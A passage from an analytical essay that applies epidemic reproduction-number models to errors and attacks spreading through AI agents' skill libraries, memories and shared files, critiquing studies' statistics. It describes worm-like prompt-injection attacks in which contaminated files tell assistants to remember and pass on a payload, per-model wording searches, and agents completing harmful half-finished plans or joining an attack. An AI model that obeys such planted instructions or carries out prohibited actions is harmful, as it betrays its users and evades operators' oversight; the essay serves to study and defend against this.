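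A filter that rejects contaminated tools just before storage would instead lower persistence, φ. One such filter kept every recognised copy out of the library. But the agent runs a new tool before storing it, so the filter can stop the spread without preventing the harm a copy does on that first run. In 49 of the 153 tasks, the payload acted before the filter checked the tool.

### A library that gets worse without an attacker

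Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that a library can contaminate itself even if nobody plants anything harmful in it. The skills in their experiment are short written instructions, and the agent reads the whole library in every task instead of searching it. After each round, the system draws new skills from records of the agent's work, with the existing skills as context, so a mistaken skill can shape later ones.

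The agent worked on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult problems that an agent has to solve on a computer's command line. With three handwritten skills and no additions, it solved 46% of them. The team then ran five rounds in which the library admitted every new skill, and five with a screening procedure:

| Round | Skills, all admitted | Tasks solved | Skills, screened | Tasks solved |
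|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues call the library size at the peak the *critical pool size*, and the change from improvement to decline a phase transition.

The peak is less certain than this suggests, because a fall from 62% to 50% is six tasks out of 50, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 percentage points wide and overlap. The paper's results by difficulty also add up to 62% for round two and 60% for round three, the reverse of the reported totals, so the peak may have come at 68 skills instead of 105.

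Shang and colleagues accept that comparisons between single rounds are weak evidence and rely on the shape of the curve, which they say chance can't produce with 50 tasks. But 12% of the possible orderings of five different values rise to a single peak and then fall. The final gap between the two libraries is stronger evidence. The system solved 11 more tasks with the screened library, though it had drawn the skills from these same 50 tasks.

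### What a peak can and can't show

Even a well-established peak in the success rate wouldn't by itself be a phase transition in the sense of R passing one. Suppose a library of k skills raises the success rate by 4√k percentage points, because each new skill adds less than the one before, and lowers it by 0.2k points, because the instructions get longer. The net gain peaks at 20 points with 100 skills, then declines because each further skill lowers the success rate more than it raises it. R is zero at every library size because no skill copies anything from another.

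Large libraries also have problems that don't involve defective skills. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to pick the right skill from libraries of different sizes. It succeeded 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The survey notes that the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the search method, the skill descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

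However, agents can select skills less accurately without solving fewer tasks. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, including those a benchmark lists as right for the task. As the collections grew, the share of used skills that were on the benchmark's list fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Yet the agents solved 36.4% of tasks with the smallest collections and 39.3% with the largest, partly because related skills can also help. These agents could choose which skills to open, while those of Shang and colleagues had to read all of them.

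There is no sign of a critical size that applies to libraries in general. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that one library grew from 5 skills to 235, and argues that a denser library narrows the performance gap. Shang and colleagues also tested their final libraries on 200 simpler command-line tasks from another benchmark. The agent solved 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the 179 unscreened skills and 69.0% with the 37 screened ones. The unscreened library was therefore still useful on other tasks when well past its supposed critical size, although its 105-skill version might have done better.

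The team could test whether success declines because of copied defects or because of the library's size. They would grow a second library to the same size, but hide the existing skills whenever the system writes new ones. Defects then couldn't pass from one skill to the next, so if success still peaked and declined, inheritance wouldn't be the explanation.

### Removing defective skills

Shang and colleagues offer evidence that new skills inherit faults from older ones. They removed eight harmful skills from the final unscreened library and recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since the peak. When they also removed the descendants of these skills, they recovered 6.7 points. They conclude that contamination is irreversible, because deleting a faulty skill leaves its reasoning in the skills that came from it.

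In one case, the agent wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program. In the next round, this led to two more skills for related operations. Both stayed after the original was gone, and the agent continued to fail four of seven related tasks. The original skill had at least two offspring, but a single case chosen as an illustration isn't enough to estimate the average number per faulty skill.

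The larger recovery is hard to interpret because the paper counts a skill as a descendant if the faulty skill was in the context when the system wrote it. The agent reads the entire library in every round, so every skill from later rounds counts, even if it copied nothing. Removing all these descendants also makes the library much smaller, which could help for reasons unrelated to inherited defects. Counting the skills that repeat a specific mistake would be more informative.

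"Irreversible" is too strong, because an operator who had kept a copy of the library from round three could restore it. The evidence suggests only that it is hard to repair a library by deleting the skills that look faulty if nobody recorded where the others came from. The experiment with Qwen3 supports this more directly, because its contaminated tools kept multiplying after all eight originals were gone.

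Removal may work better if it happens continuously. In *Selm* (2026), negative feedback lowers a skill's standing, and the system eventually stops retrieving it. Adding five skills left accuracy at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened together, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from marking skills down.

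*SkillFlow* (2026) describes a skill library that repeatedly grew and shrank. The system created about 63 skills over the whole run and kept 11. According to the paper, creating many skills and then pruning them works better than steady growth. Early pruning should also help limit contamination, because the system has less time to copy from a faulty skill when writing others.

### Screening before admission

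Shang and colleagues prefer to keep faulty skills out from the start, so each new skill must first pass three checks. A program checks its format. The agent then attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, which must not make its results worse overall. Finally, a language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.

The system builds the library one skill at a time from those that pass. At each step, it adds the skill that most improves the measured success of the whole set, and it stops when no remaining skill helps. It tests them together because two pieces of advice can each be harmless alone but conflict when the agent reads both.

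The team also switched off one part of the procedure at a time. Final success fell from 72% to 62% without the trial on separate tasks, to 64% without the joint selection, to 68% without the language model's review and to 70% without the format check. The last two drops amount to two tasks and one task out of 50, so the evidence that every part is needed is weak.

Screening lowers persistence in the formula for R because fewer new skills enter the library. But it lowers persistence for good and bad skills alike, and the screened library ended up with about a fifth as many skills as the unscreened one. Some of its advantage may therefore come from its smaller size alone. It would have been useful to compare it with a random selection of 37 skills from the unscreened library.

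The trial on separate tasks is also noisy and takes a lot of computation. Each of the 14 tasks accounts for about seven percentage points of the score, so a mildly harmful skill can easily pass by luck. If 35 new skills reach this stage in a round, testing them takes at least 490 attempts. The paper counts this check as needing no calls to a language model, but the agent making the attempts is itself a language model.

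### Rewriting a skill again and again

Skills can also deteriorate when the library doesn't grow. Developers often have a model revise an existing skill, for example to shorten it or adapt it to a new project, without testing the result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, asked six models to improve expert-written skills 30 times in a row, without tasks, results or other feedback. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on 87 tasks.

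The success rate fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. The average showed no early peak, although one model gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite before losing ground. On a set of logic questions, performance with the skills ended up no better than without them.

No single gain fits this loss. If each rewrite added 7.1 points of new loss and carried over a constant fraction of the old loss (the gain), a gain of about 0.35 would match the first and fifth rounds. But the total would level off at 10.9 points and never reach 14.6. With a gain of one, the loss would have grown by 7.1 points every round. The actual growth slows but continues past 10.9 points, perhaps because different parts of a skill disappear at different speeds.

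Guo and colleagues tested this by splitting each skill into separate items, such as paragraphs and commands. They then had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten skills survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. The rewrites therefore mainly removed what the model wouldn't have written on its own, which is also what made the expert's skill valuable.

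A rewrite loop like this can't spread an error from one skill to another. Each version has exactly one successor, so an item leaves at most one copy and its R can't exceed one. The loop does damage by losing useful items, which seldom return. Of the items that disappeared in the first rewrite and were in none of the ten self-written skills, only 6% were present again after the thirtieth.

When Guo and colleagues put all the lost items back, success recovered by 10.2 of the 14.6 points. Restoring only the items that the model hadn't written on its own recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others. Shang and colleagues recovered far less by deleting faulty skills, only 1.7 of 12.3 points. But Guo and colleagues could restore items from the experts' original text, and there may be no independent original for a library that an agent has built from its own experience.

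The team got a still better result by leaving the text unchanged, marking only the items that a model wouldn't have written itself, and asking the agent to follow those items closely. Success was then 4.8 points higher than with the original skills.

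## Agents that pass contaminated messages and memories to each other

Several agents can form a loop even if none of them reads its own output. Suppose every employee at the company with the travel-expenses assistant has a personal assistant with a private memory. One assistant writes the false 60-day limit into a memo. A colleague's assistant summarises the memo for her and saves the limit in its memory. A week later it copies the limit into a guide for new staff, and a third assistant reads the guide. The assistants never message each other, but the files their users share connect them into one self-admitting loop.

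In such a population, infected agents are easier to count than contaminated records, so R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while nearly all the others are clean. Each infection passes through a file or message, so this R covers a full cycle from agent to agent. It equals the square of the R given by a next-generation matrix that treats agents and records as two kinds of host.

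Most of the evidence comes from deliberate attacks, in which an outsider writes text that includes an instruction for an agent to pass it on. Ordinary errors contain no such instruction and probably spread less easily.

### An early condition for growth

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues derived a threshold for agents that can read images and chat in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents ask a question and send an image from their memory, and the other half answer and store the image. An image that an attacker has altered infects a clean partner with probability β. An infected agent recovers with probability γ per round, for example because newer images push the altered one out of its memory.

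An infected agent asks the questions in only half of the rounds, so early on it infects β/2 others per round. It stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, which gives

$$R = \frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

Infection therefore grows if β is above 2γ, and the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is the level 1 − 1/R from the SIS model. The time to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of the population. With β = 1 and no recovery, the formula gives about 14 extra rounds for a population a thousand times larger. In simulations with up to a million agents, one altered image in one agent's memory infected almost all of them.

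Gu and colleagues left open how a practical defence could push β below 2γ. Researchers have since measured some of the quantities in such formulas. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired infected agents with clean ones and wiped the conversation after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in the agents' files. The share of clean agents infected at each step estimates the infection probability p. The number of infected agents can grow if each one meets more than 1/p others, but the experiment fixed the number of meetings, so p was the only factor of R it measured.

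Tracking some chains for ten steps showed that an idea could keep spreading equally well while its content changed. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. Copied text can therefore have an R above one while the claim it originally carried has an R below one.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a building evacuation and tracked the spread of alarm rather than a claim. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds. Adding a critical mass to the SIS model didn't improve the fit, which suggests that one contact can be enough to pass on alarm. But late in the simulation, individual runs ranged from 0% to 76% alarmed, so a curve fitted to their average is weak evidence about how alarm spreads in any single run.

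### Who infected whom among 30 assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates R from records of who infected whom. The assistants in this study have private memories and work only on their own users' requests, as in the expenses example. A contaminated file carries a false preference or a harmful instruction, and a request to remember it and pass it on. In the main version of the attack, infected assistants also send their new files to a service run by the attacker, which restores the full text. The researchers searched for effective wording separately for each model, which took 109 to 4,002 trial runs.

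The estimates of R come from simulations of three communities of 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, with about 190 tasks per community. Three assistants in each community started with a contaminated file. Each community was run once with each of four models, and all assistants in a run used the same model. Infection reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

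| Model | R, agents infected by step 15 | Rough 95% range | R, agents infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion, k | Median generation interval, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.8–1.8 | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.6–3.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.9–2.3 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.7–2.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 |
| All four | 1.66 | 1.2–2.1 | not reported | 0.79 | 10 |

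The ranges are rough calculations from R, k and the number of early infections (19 to 30 per model), not the paper's bootstrap intervals. They are probably too narrow because the calculations are based on independent agents. Even so, the range for every model includes 1, and only the pooled estimate is clearly above 1. Kimi's high value depends on one agent that infected 19 others. Without that agent, Kimi's early R would be about 1.4.

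The reproduction number had to fall below one in later steps. Each infection has at most one parent, and the first infections have none among the agents, so the average number of infections caused by each infected agent over a whole outbreak is always below one. Only the early values are relevant to the threshold, and they may be too low. Agents infected by step 15 often infected others around step 20 or later. By step 20, between 28% and 43% of the community was already infected, so many of their contacts could not be newly infected.

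The generation interval is the time between an agent's infection and the infections it causes. The speed of an outbreak depends on both this interval and R, which determines the size of each generation. With an R of 1.66 and an interval of ten steps, the number of new infections would double about every 14 steps while clean agents were plentiful. If the same tasks took place in half the time, the number would double every seven steps with the same R. The interval was similar for all four models because it depends mostly on how often the schedule gave each assistant a task.

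The researchers used timing to find the parent of each infection. They dated an infection to the first step in which the assistant saved the attacker's claim or wrote a contaminated file. They then found the last file it had read from an already infected assistant before that step, and named the file's author as the parent. If the last file was one of the original contaminated ones, they traced the infection to that file instead.

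This rule can attribute an infection to the wrong assistant, since an infected assistant also writes clean files. A language model had checked the file for only 24 of the links, and 23 of those files were contaminated. Such errors would tend to attribute too many infections to assistants whose files many others read, making transmission look more concentrated than it was. The researchers also couldn't trace some infections to any source, and leaving these out lowers R.

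The estimates also depend on how the researchers built the communities. In a separate set of 36 smaller communities, clean assistants that read a contaminated file adopted its claim in 69% of cases with Luna and in nearly all cases with DeepSeek. But only 18% to 55% of the files they read were contaminated, depending on the model. How often assistants read such files depends partly on who shares what with whom. In the large communities, the researchers scheduled sharing so that several separate files could reach each assistant and outbreaks wouldn't die out, so an R above one is partly a result of the design.

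The attacker's service also supplies fresh text in proportion to the number of infected assistants, so R has to include its effect. The researchers tested a version without the service on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the smaller communities. The attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs, compared with 57% to 93% for the four models with the service. Most of the loss came from assistants that had the text in memory but left it out of the files they wrote. The researchers didn't estimate R for this version.

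### Why most introductions can die out when R is above one

The 318 infected assistants differed greatly in how many others they infected. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading and describe it with the dispersion parameter, k. If the number of infections per agent follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R, its variance is

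$$R + \frac{R^2}{k}$$

A very large k gives the Poisson distribution, while a small k means that a few agents cause most infections. "High dispersion" therefore corresponds to a low k, which is easy to get backwards. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6.

For this distribution, the equation for the extinction probability α from the branching process becomes

$$\alpha = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-\alpha)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

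The table uses the pooled R of 1.66 throughout and changes only k:

| k | Agents that infect nobody | One introduction dies out | At least one of three introductions lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 19% | 33% | 96% |
| 0.79 (all four models) | 41% | 64% | 74% |
| 0.37 (Kimi) | 53% | 77% | 55% |
| 0.1 (low end for SARS and COVID-19) | 75% | 92% | 23% |

Most new chains of contamination start with an agent that infects few others and end before reaching a superspreader, as with the unevenly read records in the first section. A series of failed introductions is therefore poor evidence that R is below one.

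The attack spread widely in all twelve large runs, although the chance of that was only about 2% given the R and k estimated for each model. One likely reason for the mismatch is the sharing schedule. Another is that the estimates of k include assistants infected near the end of a run, which had little time to infect others. Among assistants infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody, compared with 53% of all infected assistants.

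In these runs, assistants became superspreaders mainly because many others read their files. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. Well-connected assistants weren't noticeably easier to infect than others that were equally active.

Contaminated files also remain available for other assistants to read. One file in a DeepSeek run directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, an assistant read a contaminated file without adopting the claim, but three others later read the same file and did adopt it. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of 28 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end its contribution to R if its files remain.

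Whom the superspreaders infect also matters. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (Silva de Leonardi, 2025) shows that an epidemic can persist even when each case infects fewer than one other on average, if superspreaders tend to infect other superspreaders. This is the same averaging problem as with the general and narrow notes in the first section.

Real agent networks may have very dominant hubs, which the simulated communities lacked. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1% of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, accounted for 29% of all engagement over 30 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that Moltbook's most connected agents interact mainly with less connected ones. This should make chains of superspreaders less common, but neither study measured the spread of an error.

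### How an assumed cleanup rate produces a threshold of 21 to 32

Other researchers have measured how often an attack succeeds and assumed the remaining quantities. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. In each of 2,250 trials across five models, an infected agent tried to make a clean one store the attack permanently, carry it out and pass it on. With up to three attempts per trial, all three steps succeeded in 40% of trials with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and in 84% with MiniMax-M2.5, the least resistant.

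They then assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. Multiplying contacts by the success rate gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. Their charts label this number R₀, but it leaves out recovery. For the actual threshold, they assumed that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and converted both quantities into continuous rates:

$$\text{threshold ratio} = \frac{\ln(1 + \text{contacts} \times \text{success rate})}{-\ln(1 - \text{cleanup})}$$

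For Kimi this gives ln 3 / 0.051 = 21, and for MiniMax ln 5.2 / 0.051 = 32. Infection grows if the ratio is above one. Both ratios are far above one because the assumed cleanup rate is so small; the numerators are only 1.1 and 1.6.

| Cleanup per cycle | Threshold ratio | Lasting infected share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6–2.4 | 37–58% |

The 5% is meant to represent occasional checks by operators, and nobody has measured the true figure. The experiments show only that the agents don't remove the stored text on their own, since it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

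Zhang and colleagues conclude from the second row that frequent cleanup can't prevent infection on a large scale. That holds for the settings they chose, but not in general. The ratio is above one only if

$$(1 + \text{contacts} \times \text{success rate}) \times (1 - \text{cleanup}) > 1$$

With five contacts per cycle, infection would therefore die out if operators cleaned up more than 67% of infected Kimi agents or 81% of infected MiniMax agents each cycle. The number of contacts matters as much. At the average success rate of 63% and a cleanup rate of 50%, the ratio is 1.2 with two contacts per cycle and 0.7 with one.

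The ratio also isn't exactly R as defined here. If cleanup comes at the end of each cycle and also catches new infections, then at a cleanup rate of 5% the expected number of lasting infections over an agent's whole time as a carrier is 38 to 80, whereas the ratio is 21 to 32. Both figures cross one at the same cleanup rate, but the 21 to 32 isn't directly comparable with the 1.3 to 2.1 from the communities of 30 assistants.

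The success rates count only trials in which all three steps succeeded. This understates the spread, because an agent can pass the attack on without carrying it out. With Kimi, 55% of trials led to onward transmission, compared with the 40% used in the calculation. In other ways the rates are too high, because real agents have other messages to read and people may notice a suspicious request. The calculation also assumes that every agent mixes freely with 40,000 others, but an agent that keeps talking to the same five would soon run out of uninfected contacts.

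### Different kinds of agents in one population

Real populations will often mix several models, some more easily persuaded than others. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the threshold to this case in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They call an agent's session rogue if it proposes or carries out a prohibited action. A session can turn rogue on its own, which creates a seed, or by continuing a plan it received from another session. It can recover by correcting itself, or an operator can isolate or reset it.

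They sort sessions by model and set up a next-generation matrix, K. Its entry for spread from type a to type b is

$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{a\to b}}{\gamma_a}\, q_{a\to b}$$

Here λ is the rate at which a rogue type-a session passes its work to type-b sessions, γ is the rate at which it recovers or is contained, and q is the average probability that the recipient adopts the plan. R is the spectral radius of this matrix.

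For example, suppose a rogue session of a careful model turns 0.2 careful and 0.4 credulous sessions rogue on average, and a rogue session of a credulous model turns 0.3 careful and 0.8 credulous ones. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = 0.96$$

A credulous session causes 1.1 new rogue sessions on average, but some of these are careful sessions, which cause only 0.6 each, so R for the population is just below 1. If each credulous session causes an average of 0.9 new credulous sessions instead of 0.8, R rises to 1.04.

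Below the threshold, the matrix also gives the expected total number of rogue sessions. If the vector v records the type of the first one, the total is

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}(I-K)^{-1}v$$

This formula extends 1/(1 − R) to several types. I is the identity matrix, and the row of ones adds up the sessions of all types. In the example, the total is 15 sessions if the first rogue session is careful and 27.5 if it is credulous.

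Wu and colleagues treat R as a quantity to estimate separately for each deployment, because contact and recovery rates depend on how an operator sets up the system. Their experiments tested only whether agents continue harmful work. The researchers gave agents half-finished tasks containing a harmful plan produced with a modified model. Across 20 scenarios and four main model configurations, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks.

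If these rates were adoption probabilities and every adopter passed the plan on, R would exceed one when a rogue session handed its work to more than 1.05 to 2.5 others on average, depending on the rate. But the experiment didn't test whether the agents would pass anything on. It also counted only harmful actions, so it missed agents that adopted a plan without carrying it out.

The contact rate can differ sharply between systems that run the same model. Wu and colleagues examined software for testing many agents in parallel. With one program's default settings, an agent's workspace could fetch data from another workspace that was supposed to be isolated from it. A second program blocked such transfers by putting each workspace on its own network. If the workspaces have no other connection, R is zero in the second system, no matter how easily the model adopts a harmful plan.

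A count of infected agents can't replace these measurements. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators found about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents might have found the board through one another, through shared instructions or independently. To estimate R, investigators would need a record of what each agent had read before it joined.

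## How the reproduction number is measured, and where the estimates fail

Researchers seldom estimate the R of a data loop in more than one way. Wu and colleagues did so for their coding agents, and the two values differed by a factor of up to 12. The five main methods need different records and tend to go wrong in different directions:

| Method | What to log | What it assumes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
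| Multiply separately measured factors | Readings of each item, copies made after reading, copies kept | The factors stay the same when many copies are present | Too high if copies compete, too low if they reinforce each other |
| Fit growth over rounds | Number of contaminated items in each round | All new items come from copying, and clean hosts are plentiful | Too low near saturation, too high if errors also arrive from outside |
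| Count offspring | What the system had read before it wrote each item, and when | The log points to the right parent | Too low if the log ends early or misses items |
| Calibrate a compartment model | Totals for each group, and how long items stay in it | The model includes every way into and out of a group | Too high if outside growth counts as transmission |
| Sweep a setting | Final contamination at several values of the setting | Every run settles, and the setting affects only R | Misplaced threshold if seeds remain or runs are short |

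### Predictions, growth curves and fitted models

Multiplying the average values of the factors in R can give an estimate before any contamination has spread. But this product can differ from the average number of copies per record when the factors are correlated. Suppose half the records in a store are read eight times each, with a 0.3 probability of being copied at each reading, and the other half are read twice each, with a probability of 0.1. If every copy is kept, multiplying the averages (five readings and a probability of 0.2) gives an R of 1.0. The actual average is (2.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.3 copies per record, because the records that are read more often are also more likely to be copied at each reading.

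Competition between copies has the opposite effect. An experimenter can measure it by planting 1, 5 and then 20 copies of an error and logging how often searches return each one. R should be calculated from the rate for a single copy. If each of 20 copies is read only a quarter as often as a single copy, R is still accurate for the start of the spread but too high for later rounds.

The copy probability also has to be measured on many topics. Chen and colleagues first measured it on three, and their simulation predicted takeover in 8.5% of Gemma's runs. The observed rate on 44 other topics was 68%. The predictions for Phi-4, Granite and Ministral were also too low, by 18 to 33 percentage points. With so few topics, 17 of the 45 measured probabilities were based on fewer than 30 readings. For example, after reading eight records, seven of them false, Gemma answered falsely 76% of the time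 on the three topics and 93% of the time on the 44. This difference matters because every run began with searches that returned at least seven false records.

Estimating R from growth needs the fewest records, but the growth factor per round equals R only if each item produces all its copies within one round. In the travel-expenses example, R is 1.2 and a record stays for five weeks on average, so the number of wrong records grows by only about 4% a week. The growth rate still shows whether the loop is above or below the threshold, as long as nothing else affects the count.

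Saturation lowers the measured reproduction number. If R is 1.5 and 40% of the store is already wrong, each wrong answer causes only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones, and the loop looks subcritical. Dividing 0.9 by the clean share recovers 1.5, but this requires knowing how many clean items the error could still reach.

A growth curve is also of little use for predicting what would happen if someone changed the system. Zhou and Yan (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic in Asia*, fitted one to the cumulative SARS cases in Singapore, Hong Kong and Beijing, and its predicted total was close to the real one. Hsieh, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Epidemiology Modeling*, objected that the fit only describes the outbreak as it happened and does not answer the question of "what if?"

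A compartment model can address that question if its rates come from separate measurements. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* (Chowell, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues, 2004) drew on hospital data from Hong Kong, where the mean incubation period was 6.4 days and people entered hospital an average of 4.85 days after symptoms began. *Temporal Variability and Social Heterogeneity in Disease Transmission* (Cori, Boëlle and colleagues, 2009) modelled healthcare workers, hospital patients and the general population separately, and let contact rates change over time.

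Such measurements are rarely available for data loops, and without them the fitted rates include the effects of whatever the model leaves out, such as the new chatbot users in Wang's web calibration. *Epidemic Transmission Modelling on the Birth-death Evolving Network with Indirect Contacts* (Feng, Li and Kurths, 2026) uses separate terms for infected people who arrive from elsewhere and for infections within the area. A model of shared web text would need the same distinction.

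### Logs that end too early or miss items

Counting the copies each item causes comes closest to the definition of R, but the count is complete only when the item can't cause any more. *Reverse Engineering the Reproduction Number* (She, Smith and colleagues, 2023) expresses R as the sum of the average infections that a case causes on each day it is infectious. Its figures for COVID-19 at two American universities add up to 2.785 over nine days, including 1.148 from the first two. Stopping the count after two days would miss 59% of the infections.

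Epidemiologists long avoided this problem by estimating R only in retrospect, for periods whose secondary cases were all known. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006) describe this practice in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* and develop a method for tracking R during an epidemic.

The Wallinga–Teunis method, a widely used estimator, is for outbreaks in which nobody knows who infected whom. It divides the credit for each new case among all earlier cases, in proportion to how likely each delay is. For example, a new error might have been copied from a record written one week earlier or from one written three weeks earlier. If copying after one week is twice as common as copying after three, the more recent record gets two thirds of the credit. A record's R is the total credit it receives, so the estimate is too low for recent records, whose copies may not exist yet.

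The Cori method looks backwards and doesn't have to wait. It divides the new cases in a round by the earlier cases, each weighted by how much of its copying normally happens after that delay:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{new copies in round } t}{\sum_s w_s \times \text{contaminated items that appeared } s \text{ rounds earlier}}$$

The weights $w_s$ add up to one. Seeds belong in the denominator, because the system can copy them, but not in the numerator. In the earlier example with nine copies and one seed per round, this gives the correct value of 0.9.

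Both methods also work for data loops, and a search log improves them because it lists which records the system read, so credit can go only to those records. The delays still have to be measured in the loop itself, and they change if the operator alters how long records are kept or how often people ask questions.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also measures how many assistants a chain of infections passes through, and corrects this measure for runs that end early. In its smaller communities, which ran for 10 to 20 time steps, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped while the chain might still have been growing. Suppose ten chains make a total of 40 further steps after their first infection, and only two die out before the run ends. The estimated chance that a chain continues at each step is then 40/(40 + 2) = 95%. Counting all ten as dead would give 40/(40 + 10) = 80%.

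With this correction, the chance of continuing was 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 84% for Kimi-K2.6 and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures aren't values of R, because a chain counts as continuing whether it gains one new branch or ten. The correction also relies on delays seen in short runs, which can't include long delays, although changing the assumed delay by one step moved the results by at most 0.04.

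Missing records also lower the offspring count. If a log contains a random 80% of the contaminated records, a loop with an R of 1.2 appears to have 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 offspring per record, just below the threshold of 1.

The neuroscientists Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann dealt with a similar bias in estimates that use only totals. In a subcritical loop with steady seeds, each round's count averages R times the previous count, plus the new seeds. If we plot each count against the one before, the slope of the line estimates R, and the seeds affect only the line's height. But sampling noise flattens the line. If R is 0.9, each round has one seed on average and offspring are Poisson, an auditor who checks a random tenth of the records would find a slope of only 0.33.

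Their remedy is to also compare counts that are more than one round apart. Over k rounds the slope is $bR^k$, where b is the factor by which incomplete sampling flattens the slope. In the example, b is 0.37, so the slope is 0.33 over one round and 0.30 over two. Dividing the second slope by the first cancels b and recovers R, which is 0.9. This takes a long record under constant conditions, because the auditor in the example sees only one contaminated item per round on average.

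### Cutting the return path

A model can also repeat a mistake without copying it. Suppose the expenses assistant writes "60 days" in 30% of its answers after reading a wrong record. With five readings and 80% of copies kept, that gives the R of 1.2 used before. But if the assistant also writes "60 days" in 12% of its answers when it hasn't read a wrong record, reading one adds only 18 percentage points. R is therefore 5 × 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loop is subcritical.

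An experimenter can measure that background rate by running the same system with the assistant's saved answers excluded from search results. The assistant gets the same questions and outside documents, and the software still saves its answers. Errors that still appear can't come from the loop. If the experimenter repeats this run with only verified outside documents, the remaining errors are the model's own.

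For example, suppose 90 of every 1,000 answers are wrong in normal operation, 40 with the return path cut, and 25 when the outside documents are also verified. The model then makes 25 mistakes on its own, outside documents cause 15, and the loop adds the other 50. If the loop has settled at this level and clean answers are plentiful, the earlier rule for the share of seeds gives R = 1 − 40/90 ≈ 0.56. If errors are growing, and grow just as fast with the return path cut, the growth comes from outside the loop.

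Cutting the path also removes correct answers, which may lead the model to make more mistakes of its own. Replacing the saved answers with verified ones of similar length would keep the amount the model reads the same. Some of the experiments described earlier had such controls. Druck and Smith ran simulations without self-authored articles, and Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on labels that its later answers couldn't change.

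Wu and colleagues compared their contaminated libraries with a control that had no payload. Contamination was up to 32 percentage points higher with the payload. The highest rate was 41.8%, so that model's rate in the control must have been about 10% or more. The contaminated outputs in the control must have another source, such as the surrounding text or code that the model would have written anyway. An estimate of the copy probability should exclude such cases.

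The log from Chen and colleagues' main experiment provides a partial check. Four of the five models sometimes read eight true records. This happened 822 times in all, and the rate of false answers in those cases was 0% to the nearest percentage point. But the copy function counts every false answer, whether or not it repeats the planted figure. About a third of Qwen3 8B's false answers gave a different wrong figure. Some of these may be copies of figures the model invented earlier, but the log doesn't show which are copies and which are new.

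Nobody can cut the return path of the web, just as nobody can restart a real epidemic to try a different intervention, as She and colleagues point out. Researchers can restart a loop in a laboratory, but they can't reproduce its results exactly. Chen and colleagues accidentally ran the same experiment twice, with the same random seeds and with the models set to choose their most likely words, and two of the three takeover rates still changed by one run in fifteen.

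### Why five rounds can't settle a close case

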